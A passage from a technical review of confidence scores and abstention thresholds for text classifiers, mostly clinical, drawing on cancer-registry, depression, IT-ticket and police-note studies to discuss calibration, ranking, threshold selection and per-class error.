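*Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease* (Wu, Zhang and Woodland, 2024), an older study, reports the same pattern in classifiers of automatic transcripts of clinical interviews and picture descriptions. It fitted a correction that changes the scores but keeps their order. For a standard neural network on the depression task, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.312 to 0.217, while AUROC stayed the same because it depends only on the order of the scores.

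When Wu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 with their own method, accuracy increased from 80.0% to 92.0% for Alzheimer's disease and from 74.5% to 83.1% for depression. They do not report how many people the higher threshold left without an answer, so we cannot tell whether the gain in accuracy justified the unanswered cases.

### How far the ranking is from ideal

The best possible ranking would put every right label above every wrong one. With this ranking, a classifier that is right on a share $a$ of all documents could reach perfect accuracy at any coverage up to $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, its accuracy would be $a/c$. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy the selective classification gap.

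The word-based ticket classifier was right on 84.7% of tickets, so an ideal ranking would make no errors at 70.5% coverage. Its actual accuracy there was 95.0%, 5 points short. The care-pathway model was right on 34.8% of encounters, so an ideal ranking would also make no errors at 23% coverage. Its actual accuracy there was 64.3%, almost 36 points short.

The paper's main theoretical result is an upper limit on the gap, as a sum of five terms:

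- noise in the task itself, where even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong,
- the model's own weakness compared with that best classifier,
- ranking error,
- chance variation from testing on a limited number of documents,
- imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the documents the system meets in use.

The ranking error is the difference in accuracy between selecting the documents whose answers have the highest true probability of being right and selecting those with the highest confidence scores. Both selections contain the same share $c$ of the documents and use the same classifier answers. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which documents are selected, so it cannot reduce this error.

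The sum is more useful for listing what can contribute to the gap than for estimating the gap's size. Under the paper's definition for two classes, the term for model weakness is the average distance between the probability that the answer is right and the probability that the true label is "yes". When the model confidently and correctly answers "no", the first probability is near 1 and the second is near 0, so the answer counts as a large weakness. The limit can therefore be far above the real gap.

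The problems on the checklist have different remedies. Ambiguous notes need better labels or a person's judgment, and a weak model needs to be replaced with a stronger one. For ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that use more information than the model's top probability. In their photograph tests, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. In their other experiments, the gap widened as the test data became less like the training data, including on tissue images from a different hospital system. None of the main experiments uses clinical text, but the argument about order is mathematical and applies to any kind of document.

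They also describe a test that a hospital could run by training a second model to predict, for each document, whether the first model's label is right. If the second model predicts this better than the confidence score, there is still ranking error to remove. If it does no better, a new threshold or correction probably won't help much.

### When accuracy rises steadily with the threshold

A threshold can work without ideal ranking, as long as no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it (see the first section). Doku calls such a band an inversion zone. A stricter condition, which rules out inversion zones, is that for any two documents, the one with the higher score is at least as likely to have the right label.

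For the hospital encounters, which came from the MIMIC-IV research database, accuracy rose at every step from the lowest of five score bands to the highest. The scores combined how far the best pathway was ahead of the second best with how much of the relevant evidence the encounter's codes contained. A classifier of free-text notes would need its own check.

Doku suggests testing the stricter condition with a rank correlation between score and accuracy, which was 0.349 for the hospital encounters. But a positive correlation is weak evidence. In another of the paper's experiments, the correlation was 0.043 and highly statistically significant, but abstention made the results worse. Comparing the accuracy of the bands is a more direct test.

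In that experiment, a model trained on older film ratings predicted newer ones. Its confidence depended on how many ratings it had seen for the user and the film. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the average error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than withholding nothing. When the test involved users or films missing from the training data, withholding more predictions almost always reduced the error.

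This happened because a count of past ratings measures a lack of data, and the larger problem here was that people's tastes had changed. Recalibrating on recent ratings did not help. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without it. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between five models worked better, and the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 with 25% withheld. After a change in coding rules, a classifier of medical notes could likewise keep giving high scores to diagnoses with thousands of old examples, even if the new rules had made those examples misleading.

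An inversion can also come from a badly designed score. In data on online advertising, Doku first combined several features using hand-picked weights, and users in the low-confidence group bought more often than those in the middle group. A simple statistical model that learned the weights from the same features removed the inversion.

### Three kinds of confidence in language models

A classifier built on a language model can take its confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens it writes, from a number it outputs when prompted for one, or from agreement between several predictions. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the first two in *DepressLLM*. They fine-tuned language models to detect depression from transcripts in which people described one happy and one distressing memory. Each person's correct label came from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with 5 or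 more counting as depression.

Their model assigns a probability to each of the 28 possible scores. The probability of depression, $P$, is the sum of the probabilities for scores of 5 and above, and the confidence is $2\,|P - 0.5|$. $P$ can be high even when no single score has a high probability. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 each to scores of 12, 13 and 14, the highest single probability is 0.3, but $P$ is at least 0.9.

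With no threshold, the model was right on 72.8% of 740 people whose transcripts it had not seen. At a confidence of 0.5, it answered for 67.7% of people and was right on 80.0% of them. At 0.95, it answered for 11.5% and was right on 92.9% of them. A confidence of 0.95 on this scale means that $P$ is at least 0.975 or at most 0.025, which is stricter than a threshold of 0.95 on an ordinary probability. At that threshold, the model answered for about 85 people and got 6 wrong. Calibrated probabilities would have led to about 2 errors at most, so the scores were probably somewhat too high, although 85 people are too few to be certain.

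Moon and colleagues also had a version of the model output its confidence as a percentage. Filtering on that percentage made the results worse as the threshold rose, so the people given the highest percentages were classified correctly less often than the rest. A third version answered only "normal" or "depressed". Its token probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones better than the stated percentages did, but not as well as the sum over all 28 scores.

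Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 errors that a closely related version of the model had made with a confidence of at least 0.95. Both agreed with the model rather than the questionnaire in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the remaining 4. Some people may have underreported their symptoms, so some of the apparent ranking error could come from wrong labels in the test data. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the psychiatrists commented on the model's explanations, which may have influenced them, and did not review any cases where the model and the questionnaire agreed.

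Gupta compared stated confidence with agreement, also on a classification task. Four language models each sorted 1,000 IT tickets into eight categories, both with and without a few examples in the prompt. All eight sets of predictions were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.33 and 0.59. Isotonic regression, a correction that never reverses the order of two scores, cut the ECE to between 0.01 and 0.05 but changed AUROC by at most 0.007.

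GPT-4o-mini with examples returned a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. The correction changed every score to 0.480. This brought the scores close to the model's actual accuracy, but because they were all the same, they still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, much like the scores of classifier A at the start of this section.

The agreement score was the share of predictors that chose the same category. The table gives AUROC for four of the eight sets. In the last column, the vote also includes the word-based classifier.

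| Language model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement among language models | Agreement including the word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with examples | 47.7% | 0.664 | 0.590 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 45.9% | 0.500 | 0.593 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 35.5% | 0.555 | 0.718 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3-8B, with examples | 25.5% | 0.601 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

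Agreement among the language models ranked answers better than stated confidence did in seven of the eight sets. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, which was also the most accurate. Agreement may help weak models most because a weak model that disagrees with all the others is usually wrong. Adding the word-based classifier improved the ranking in every set, but that classifier was trained on more than 33,000 labelled tickets and was right on 84.7% of them alone. If such a classifier is available, it would be simpler to use its labels.

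Even after the correction, the language models were not ready to be used on their own. When Gupta applied the break-even threshold of 0.8, seven of the eight sets had no ticket above it. The eighth, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, had 19, all labeled correctly. The prompts named the categories but did not define them, so better instructions might have improved both the labels and the scores.

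Agreement is less useful when it comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. The models had to recall a name or a fact rather than classify text. Confidence was the average probability (geometric mean) of the tokens in the answer. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

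After post-training, there were 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers scored at 0.95 or higher. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which keeps rewarding a larger difference in probability between the two even when the difference is already large.

The next test covered only answers scored at 0.95 or higher. Of Mistral-7B's 5,537 answers in this range, 74.6% were right, and withholding the fifth with the lowest scores raised accuracy to 77.7%. For the Qwen model, the same step raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. With an ideal ranking, withholding a fifth would have raised both models' accuracy to over 92%. Asking the same question ten times and measuring agreement was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535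 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen, because the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Some of this weakness comes from the narrow range, since answers scored between 0.95 and 1 differ little from one another. It still matters if a threshold of 0.95 lets through too many errors and someone hopes to fix that by raising it to 0.98. The figures for a clinical classifier could be better or worse, because choosing a diagnosis from a fixed list is a different task from recalling an obscure fact. Recalculating AUROC on only the labels above the intended threshold would show whether a stricter threshold is likely to remove errors or mostly correct labels.

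## Choosing the threshold and checking it on unseen documents

Even when right labels mostly score higher than wrong ones, someone still has to pick a value for the threshold. That takes two sets of documents with known correct labels, neither of them used for training. The developers choose the threshold on the first set (the validation data) and check it on the second (the test data). The steps are:

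1. Fix a target before looking at any results, such as a precision of at least 97%.
2. Calculate precision, recall and coverage on the validation data at every candidate threshold. This is a threshold sweep.
3. Take the smallest threshold that meets the target.
4. Freeze it, together with the model and the software that prepares the text.
5. Measure precision, recall and coverage on the test data, and report those figures.

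Step 3 uses the smallest value because a higher one would withhold more documents than the target requires. In the 1,000-note example from the first section, a target of 80% precision gives a threshold of 0.8. None of the three thresholds meets a target of 97%, since the highest precision is 89%, so the developers would need a better model or a lower target.

If developers use a test result to adjust the threshold, those test documents have become validation data, and the developers need new ones for the final test. All reports on one patient should also stay in the same set, because they often repeat each other and a test on near-copies of the training reports is too easy.

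### The sweep at US cancer registries

Cancer registries in the US record new tumours, largely from pathology reports that staff read by hand. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* (De Angeli, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained to do this reading. It assigns five labels: the organ (site), the part of the organ (subsite), the side of the body (laterality), the tissue type (histology) and the tumour's behaviour, such as benign or malignant. Registries in five states required 97% accuracy on a standard test set before using a model.

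For each of the five tasks, the team tried every threshold from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001 and chose the smallest one at which selective accuracy on the validation data reached 97%. The training and validation reports came from five registries. The test used 441,732 reports from a sixth registry, which the team picked because an earlier model had lost the most accuracy there.

| Task | Possible labels | Coverage on the sixth registry | Selective accuracy |
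|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Subsite | 326 | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Laterality | 7 | 87.8% | 96.1% |
| Histology | 639 | 23.9% | 95.1% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 99.5% | 97.7% |

Four of the five tasks missed the target. For subsite, 5.6% of the labels were wrong, compared with a target of 3%. Over the 152,485 reports that got a subsite label, that is about 8,500 errors instead of 4,600. Chance can't explain the difference, because with so many reports it would change the error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

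De Angeli and colleagues mostly blame differences between registries and suggest aiming higher than 97% on the validation data. That would work if we knew how much higher to aim, but finding out requires reports from the new registry with known correct labels. With enough of those, it would be simpler to repeat the threshold sweep there.

The team also trained 1,000 copies of the network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs, which raised histology coverage from 23.9% to 34.2%. Registries can't easily run 1,000 networks, so the team trained a single "student" network to imitate the average. The student covered 27.2% of reports, which was 14,710 more reports than the original network covered. At two minutes' reading per report, that saves about 490 hours. Its selective accuracy was also slightly higher, at 95.8%, but still below the target.

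### A threshold against a network trained to abstain

The registries had another way to abstain. Their "deep abstaining classifier" has an extra output for "no answer" and learns during training when to use it. Let $q$ be the probability the network gives to abstaining on a report, and $\ell$ its ordinary training loss on that report, which is large when it gives the correct label a low probability. Training minimizes

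$$(1-q)\,\ell + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

Raising $q$ shrinks the first term, so reports the network would get wrong add less to the loss, but it increases the second term, the penalty for abstaining. For a fixed $\ell$, the best $q$ is 0 if $\ell \le \alpha$ and $1 - \alpha/\ell$ otherwise, so $\alpha$ works like a threshold on the loss. The software adjusts $\alpha$ during training until accuracy on the answered reports reaches the target. Changing the target therefore requires retraining the network, whereas an ordinary threshold only requires another sweep.

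Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, compared this network with thresholds on four different scores:

- the top label's probability,
- the gap between the two highest probabilities,
- the top probability divided by the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the labels,
- an estimate of the chance of being right, based on how scores are distributed among right and wrong labels.

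They kept the 97% target, about the accuracy registrars reach by hand. They tuned the thresholds on 398,266 reports from five registries and tested them on 371,820 newer reports from the same registries. This time every score met the target on all four tasks (the study left out behaviour). The best coverage was 31.1% for histology and 40.3% for subsite.

In a separate comparison on subsite, with every method tuned to the same validation accuracy as the abstaining network, the best threshold labelled 138,949 reports and the network labelled 134,152. Both were right on 98%. Choosing the best of four thresholds favours them slightly, but the gap in coverage was 1.3 points, and with this many reports chance accounts for only about a tenth of a point. The threshold's advantage is real but small, and the stronger reason to use one is that it needs no retraining.

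The 98% is also one percentage point above the 97% the registries asked for, and the extra accuracy lowers coverage. Peluso and colleagues propose adjusting the validation target in future work so that the test result is just above 97%. This would mean tuning on the test data, so they would need a third set of reports to measure the system's accuracy.

At the time of the study, 13 registries were using the coding software on more than 3 million reports a year. At 31.1% coverage, more than 900,000 of those would get a histology label without a person reading them.

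The abstaining network can meet a 97% target and still abstain on most reports for some tasks. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) later trained it on about a million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. It met the target on all five tasks but labelled only 21.5% of reports for histology and 28.0% for subsite. Only 12.7% of reports got all five labels. The journal version, *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026), describes the classifier as currently deployed and gives the same histology coverage, about 22%.

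Without abstention, a similar network got 78.6% of histology labels right. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct label above every wrong one, it could have labelled 81% of reports at 97% accuracy. Part of the shortfall comes from the reference labels. Registrars assign one histology code to a tumour, sometimes using several documents, and every report on that tumour gets the code even if its own text doesn't support it. Some codes also overlap. For example, adenocarcinoma of the lung is a type of non-small cell carcinoma, which has its own code.

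### An average target or a cost for each label

A 97% target applies to the average across all accepted labels, while the cost rules from the second section apply to each label separately. A threshold that meets the target can therefore accept labels that the cost rules would reject, or reject labels that they would accept.

In Dhaubhadel and colleagues' behaviour task, the target was too lenient. The network was right 98% of the time without abstaining, so it withheld only 0.3% of reports. Some of the labels it accepted may have been close to guesses, with thousands of easy reports keeping the average accuracy high. For histology, the target may be too strict. Based on the network's accuracy without abstention, about 73% of the withheld labels would have been right. The costs Gupta assumed for IT tickets gave a break-even probability of 0.8, and many of the withheld labels probably had a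 higher chance than that of being right.

Researchers at Stanford instead set thresholds based on how serious each type of error was. Their models searched pathology reports for diagnoses of glioblastoma (a brain cancer) and surgery for rectal cancer. To measure seriousness, they asked clinicians and the staff who read charts how many charts they would review by hand to avoid one false positive or one miss. They received seven responses and dropped one as an outlier. The other six averaged 13.5 reviews for a false positive and 8 for a miss.

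With calibrated scores, those costs would put the upper threshold at $1 - 1/13.5 = 0.93$ and the lower threshold at $1/8 = 0.125$. The researchers searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost rather than relying on calibration, and they sent every chart that scored between the two to a person.

For glioblastoma, precision rose from 89% with a single threshold to 98% with two. Specificity, the share of non-cases that the system correctly rejects, rose from 79% to 96%. Recall rose from 94% to 96%, presumably among the charts the system classified without human review. People read 43% of the charts, but the total cost, including their time, fell by 51%. For the three surgery models, people read only 5 to 10% of charts.

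The researchers could judge whether reading 43% of the charts was worth it by weighing errors against reviews, which a precision target alone wouldn't have let them do. But the result depends on the opinions of six people. If those six had valued a false positive at 5 reviews, the upper limit with calibrated scores would have been 0.80.

Some developers set a limit on one type of error, which implicitly decides how serious that error is relative to the other type. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a classifier for the Kentucky registry that decides whether a report describes a cancer the registry must record. They wanted to miss as few of these reports as possible while wrongly flagging less than 10% of the non-reportable ones. They varied the weights used in training rather than a threshold, but this involves the same trade-off.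 The approximate counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Training weights | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,700 | about 5,500 |
| 15 to 1 | 478 | 25,448 |
| 30 to 1 | about 300 | about 33,700 |

They chose the middle version. It requires staff to read about six more reports than no weighting does for each miss avoided. The last version would have added roughly 50 more for each further miss avoided. The 10% limit makes sense if avoiding a miss is worth between about six and 50 extra readings. A registry that would accept 100 extra readings to avoid one missed cancer should raise the limit.

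Another option is to set the threshold where the curve of recall against withheld reports flattens out. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (2025) used this method to choose a threshold of 0.955 for a system that detects whether a cancer has spread. The system then kept 72.9% of reports, and recall rose from 0.894 to 0.969, but the higher figure excludes the withheld reports, which included 48% of those that described a spread. The shape of the curve doesn't reflect the staff time needed for review or the harm from errors, so a registry can't use it to decide whether staff should read about half of the most important reports.

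### How many labels to check

A test on a few dozen documents can't show that precision is at least 97%. If the system's true error rate is 3%, the chance that a random sample of $n$ of its labels contains no errors is $0.97^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 99$. So someone who checks 99 randomly sampled labels and finds them all correct can say with 95% confidence that precision is at least 97%.

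If the sample contains errors, it has to be larger. Let $e$ be the number of wrong labels among the $n$ checked. The upper limit on the error rate, at confidence $1-\delta$, is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of finding $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a limit of 3%, the required samples are:

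| Wrong labels found | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 157 |
| 2 | 208 |
| 3 | 257 |

These are the smallest samples that can pass, and a good system will often fail with so few labels. If true precision is 98%, the chance of 99 correct labels in a row is only 14%. Giving that system about an 80% chance of passing would require checking roughly 1,600 labels. A system whose true precision is closer to the target would need an even larger sample.

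The calculation counts only documents the system labelled. At 22% coverage, a random sample must include about 450 reports to yield 99 labelled ones. Sampling directly from the labelled reports takes less work but measures only precision. Measuring recall also requires reading documents without the label. For a disease in 2% of notes, someone would have to read about 5,000 notes to find 100 true cases.

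The Stanford glioblastoma figures come from a small test set of about 264 charts, of which the system decided about 150. The published rates suggest that around 100 of those were positive. Two errors in 100 would give a precision of 98%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence would be about 94%. The surgery models' results may be inflated because the researchers split 601 charts from 298 patients at random by chart, so many patients probably had charts in both the training and test data.

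### Why a sweep flatters its own result

The 99-label calculation assumes that someone chose the threshold before looking at the test labels. A sweep tests many thresholds and selects one that performs well, possibly by luck.

Suppose that every label scoring above 0.9 has a 95% chance of being right, whatever its exact score. The true precision is then 95% at every threshold in that range, which is below a target of 97%. But as a sweep raises the threshold, it eventually leaves only the 20 highest-scoring labels, and there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that all 20 are right, which would give a measured precision of 100%. The target could also be met by luck at thresholds that leave 21 labels, 22 and so on, so the overall probability of a false success is higher than 36%.

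Separate test data removes this problem, because a threshold that looked good by luck has no particular advantage on new documents. Requiring a minimum number of labels above any candidate threshold also helps. Luck matters a lot when the validation set is a few hundred notes from one hospital, but little when it is hundreds of thousands of reports, as at the registries, unless coverage is tiny.

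In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) correct for the search over thresholds, so that the data used to choose the threshold can also support a guarantee. Their method sorts the $m$ validation documents by score, starts with a threshold in the middle, and calculates the upper limit $b$ from the formula above. If $b$ is below the permitted error rate, the next threshold is lower. Otherwise, it is higher. Each step halves the range, so the search needs only $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps.

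To correct for this, use $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$ at each step. If each of $k$ limits has a chance of at most $\delta/k$ of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most $\delta$. With 5,000 validation documents there are 13 steps, so $\delta/k$ is $0.05/13$, or about 0.4%. A threshold with no errors above it now needs 183 labels instead of 99. The same correction for all 999 thresholds in the registries' sweep would require 326 labels.

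The proof sketch assumes that each threshold is fixed in advance, but in the search, the next threshold to try depends on earlier results. A hospital can avoid this by writing down ten thresholds before it looks at any labels and giving each one a tenth of the 5%. It then needs 174 error-free labels, slightly fewer than the search requires.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on photographs, with $\delta$ set to 0.001. In all 38 runs they report, the error rate on new photographs stayed below the calculated limit. In one run, with 100 categories and a permitted error rate of 2%, 1.2% of the accepted answers were wrong on the photographs used to set the threshold. On new photographs, 1.9% were wrong, just under the calculated limit of 1.97%. Without the correction, a user would have expected an error rate of only about 1.2% on new photographs.

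The guarantee assumes that future documents come from the same source as the validation documents. It wouldn't have prevented the failure of the 2022 registry thresholds, which happened because the sixth registry's reports were different. A change in prevalence also breaks the assumption. Conformal methods, which provide a newer family of guarantees, usually rely on a similar assumption.

### What the test documents contain

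The Kentucky registry first used a classifier trained in Seattle. It was 98.6% accurate on Seattle's reports but flagged too many non-reportable ones in Kentucky. On the Kentucky test set, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of non-reportable reports and missed 1.0% of reportable ones. A model trained in Kentucky wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 0.3%.

The 9.7% depends heavily on which reports were in the test set. The Seattle model had already rejected about half of them, and no person had checked those. Hands and colleagues counted all of these as non-reportable and sensibly included them to match what the registry receives. Among the reports that a person had categorized, the local model wrongly flagged 29.0% of the non-reportable ones. If the team had used only the categorized reports, the chosen version would have far exceeded its 10% limit.

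The same study shows why the text-preparation software has to be frozen along with the threshold. When the team reran the Seattle model on the reports it had rejected, it flagged 1.8% of them. The model was the same, but updates to the text-extraction software had changed its input.

Errors in the reference labels can make a system look better or worse than it is. If registrars are right 97% of the time, a perfect classifier would agree with them on about 97% of reports. De Angeli and colleagues inspected some of the reports on which all 1,000 of their networks agreed with each other but disagreed with the registrar, and found that the registrar's label was wrong in every one.

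In Kentucky, labeling errors made the classifier look better. Reviewers who reread 600 test reports without relying on the original labels found that 62 of the 300 marked reportable weren't, while only 1 of the 300 marked non-reportable should have been reportable. The original staff had worked quickly and kept anything that might be a cancer, and the model had learned to do the same, flagging 61 of the 62. If the sample is representative, the model's precision is roughly 70%, compared with the 86% calculated from the original labels. A larger test set with the same kind of labels would have reduced the statistical uncertainty around the 86% without correcting the error.

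## Measuring the effect on each class

The cancer registries' 97% target was an average over all the labels in a task. An average can hide one class that the model assigns too often and another that it assigns far too rarely. Detecting this requires calculating precision, recall and the predicted-to-actual ratio separately for each class.

### Five kinds of memory at three thresholds

The Autobiographical Memory Task is a test used in depression research. People read a cue word and write down a memory that it brings to mind. Those who recall few specific events tend to have more episodes of depression. Trained researchers normally sort the answers into five classes by hand:

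- specific: a single event that lasted less than a day,
- extended: an event that lasted longer, such as a holiday,
- categoric: something that happened repeatedly,
- associate: a thought related to the cue word that isn't a memory,
- omission: no memory at all.

Mistica, Haylock and colleagues (2024), in *A natural language model to automate scoring of autobiographical memories*, automated this with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They used 17,632 English texts that people had scored. They split the texts into 20 parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other 19. If no class scored high enough, the system left the text for a person. The last column below is calculated from precision and recall, except for the 5.5%, which comes from the study.

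| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Texts left without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.87 | at most about 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.85 | about 3% |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 5.5% |

At 0.55, people would have to score only about one text in 18, and 91% of the system's own labels would be right.

The team also trained a two-class version that separated specific memories from everything else. Its precision and recall were 0.89 at all three thresholds. This would be expected if the two scores sum to one, because the top score is then never below 0.50. Thresholds of 0.45 and 0.50 would withhold nothing, and 0.55 would withhold only the few texts whose top score is between 0.50 and 0.55.

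The two-class version was slightly less accurate on new texts, scoring 85% on 5,880 memories that 244 of the participants wrote three months later. The five-class results below all come from the original texts.

### A rise in recall that a threshold cannot cause

Recall rose from 0.85 to 0.86 when the threshold went from 0.50 to 0.55. As the first section explained, this can't happen with a fixed model and fixed texts. Rounding didn't cause the rise, because it never reverses the order of two numbers.

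The evaluation must have counted withheld texts as misses, because overall precision and recall are five points apart at a threshold of 0.55. If it had left those texts out, which can make recall appear to rise, every remaining text would have one label, and overall precision and recall would be nearly equal.

The rise most likely occurred because Mistica and colleagues retrained the model for each threshold. Two training runs on the same texts usually give slightly different models, and the one behind the 0.55 row may have been better. The team describes the threshold as a step applied after prediction, which should have left the model unchanged, and doesn't explain the rise.

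The labels lost when the threshold rose from 0.45 to 0.55 also suggest a different model. About 5% of texts lost their label, but recall fell by only one point, so about one in five of the lost labels was right. If the scores were calibrated, labels scoring around 0.5 would be right about half the time.

The study also trained separate models on each of the three collections that make up the 17,632 texts. The recall of these models never rose as the threshold increased.

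| Texts used | Precision at 0.45 and 0.55 | Recall at 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from US adults | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.89, 0.86 |
| 1,488 from people with depression | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| 6,144 from young Australians | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| All combined | 0.87, 0.91 | 0.87, 0.86 |

The separate models gained one to four points of precision and lost about as much recall, or more. The combined model gained four points of precision and lost only one point of recall, so the threshold alone probably does not explain its result. Applying every threshold to the same saved scores from a single run would isolate the threshold's effect.

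### Labels given and labels deserved

Mistica and colleagues report precision, recall and the number of texts for each class at a threshold of 0.55. The last two columns here are calculated from those figures. The number of true positives is recall times the number of texts in the class, and dividing it by precision gives the number of times the classifier assigned that label.

| Class | Texts in the class | Precision | Recall | Labels given | Predicted-to-actual ratio |
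|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 8,802 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 8,520 | 0.97 |
| Categoric | 4,165 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 4,260 | 1.02 |
| Extended | 2,852 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 2,470 | 0.87 |
| Associate | 1,113 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 870 | 0.79 |
| Omission | 687 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 560 | 0.81 |

The labels add up to about 16,680 for 17,619 texts (13 fewer than the full collection), which leaves 5.3% without a label. That is close to the reported 5.5%, so the calculation seems sound.

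At the highest threshold, the system still slightly over-predicts "categoric", with about 600 false positives and 500 misses. Because the published figures are rounded, the ratio of predicted to true labels could be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.04. The other four classes get too few labels, and "associate" gets only 79 for every 100 it should have. Precision alone would not reveal this difference, because "categoric" and "associate" differ by only two points in precision.

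Counting these labels would overstate the number of categoric memories and understate the number of associates. Comparing shares among only the labelled texts wouldn't fix this, because categoric memories make up 25.5% of those texts but 23.6% of all the texts.

Having people score the withheld texts would make the over-prediction worse, because they would add the categoric memories that the system had withheld while the 600 false positives would stay. The ratio would remain 1.02 if the system had withheld none of the 500 missed categoric texts, and would rise to 1.14 if it had withheld all of them. The true figure is between these, depending on how many misses the system withheld and how many it put in another class.

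These ratios treat the original human scores as correct, but some were wrong. Researchers rescored 826 texts on which the model and the original scorer disagreed, without knowing which score was the model's. The main rescorer agreed with the model 64% of the time and with the original scorer 31%. The model's precision is therefore probably higher than the table suggests. Correcting the human scores could raise or lower the ratios, because each correction changes the number of texts in two classes. The researchers didn't rescore texts on which the two agreed, so they couldn't find mistakes that both had made.

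### What the 95.7% accuracy counts

The study's headline accuracy is 95.7%, but its class table implies that only about 87% of texts got the right label. The two figures are compatible if the study used one-versus-rest counting, which scores each text as five yes-or-no questions, one for each class.

Suppose the system labels a specific memory "categoric". It makes two mistakes, because it should have said yes to "specific" and no to "categoric". It correctly says no to the other three classes, so it scores 60% even though its label is wrong. If it withholds the label, its only mistake is failing to say yes to "specific", and it scores 80%.

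For the whole collection, the class table implies about 1,440 false positives and 2,376 misses, and there are five questions for each of the 17,619 texts:

$$1 - \frac{1{,}440 + 2{,}376}{5 \times 17{,}619} = 95.7\%$$

This matches the published figure. By the same method, a system that withheld every label would be 80% accurate.

One-versus-rest accuracy is especially misleading for small classes. It is 97.1% for "associate" and 93.6% for "specific", even though the system misses a third of the associates and only 8% of the specific memories. Most texts are not associates, so almost any system will correctly label most texts as non-associates.

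Anyone comparing two systems should therefore check how each one's accuracy was calculated. The share of all texts labelled correctly (87% here) and the share of assigned labels that are correct (91%) are more useful than the 95.7% figure.

### Higher precision with unknown recall

A more recent study, *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (Cook, Weir and Humphreys, 2025), reports how a threshold affected each class's precision, but not how it affected recall. The study classified short notes by UK police officers according to whether the suspect was the victim's ex-partner, current partner or relative. The notes aren't medical, but like many clinical notes they are brief, averaging 46 words, and full of abbreviations.

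Current partners were the hardest class because officers often wrote "partner" without saying whether the relationship had ended. The researchers tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then set each threshold so that the model labelled 60% of the notes.

| Precision of each model | Current partner | Ex-partner | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
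| Random forest, all notes labelled | 71% | 78% | 91% |
| Random forest, 60% labelled | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| DistilBERT, all notes labelled | 73% | 85% | 93% |
| DistilBERT, 60% labelled | 91% | 92% | 96% |

The weakest class improved the most with both models. Before abstention, DistilBERT had a recall of 82% for current partners and gave that label to about 112 notes for every 100 that were about current partners. The test set had roughly 1,250 such notes, so about 380 of the current-partner labels were wrong. With the threshold, at most about 100 were wrong.

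It is much harder to tell how many correct labels the threshold removed. Across all classes, DistilBERT's recall must have fallen from 82% to about 55%, counting withheld notes as misses. But Cook and colleagues don't report recall for each class after abstention. The published figures are consistent with a recall for current partners anywhere from almost zero to 82%, depending on which notes the model withheld, though the low end is unlikely.

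The model may therefore have changed from over-predicting current partners to badly under-predicting them. A police force that used the labels to count cases would need to know whether its count was too high or too low. The researchers could settle this just by reporting how many notes from each true class the model abstained on.

The two models also needed very different thresholds to reach the same coverage. At a threshold of 0.90, DistilBERT labelled about 60% of notes, while the random forest labelled fewer than 10%.

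All three relationship types were fairly common, with the rarest making up 20% of the notes. When the researchers tried the same approach on other details that hardly varied between records, performance fell almost to zero.

### Rarer conditions in intensive care

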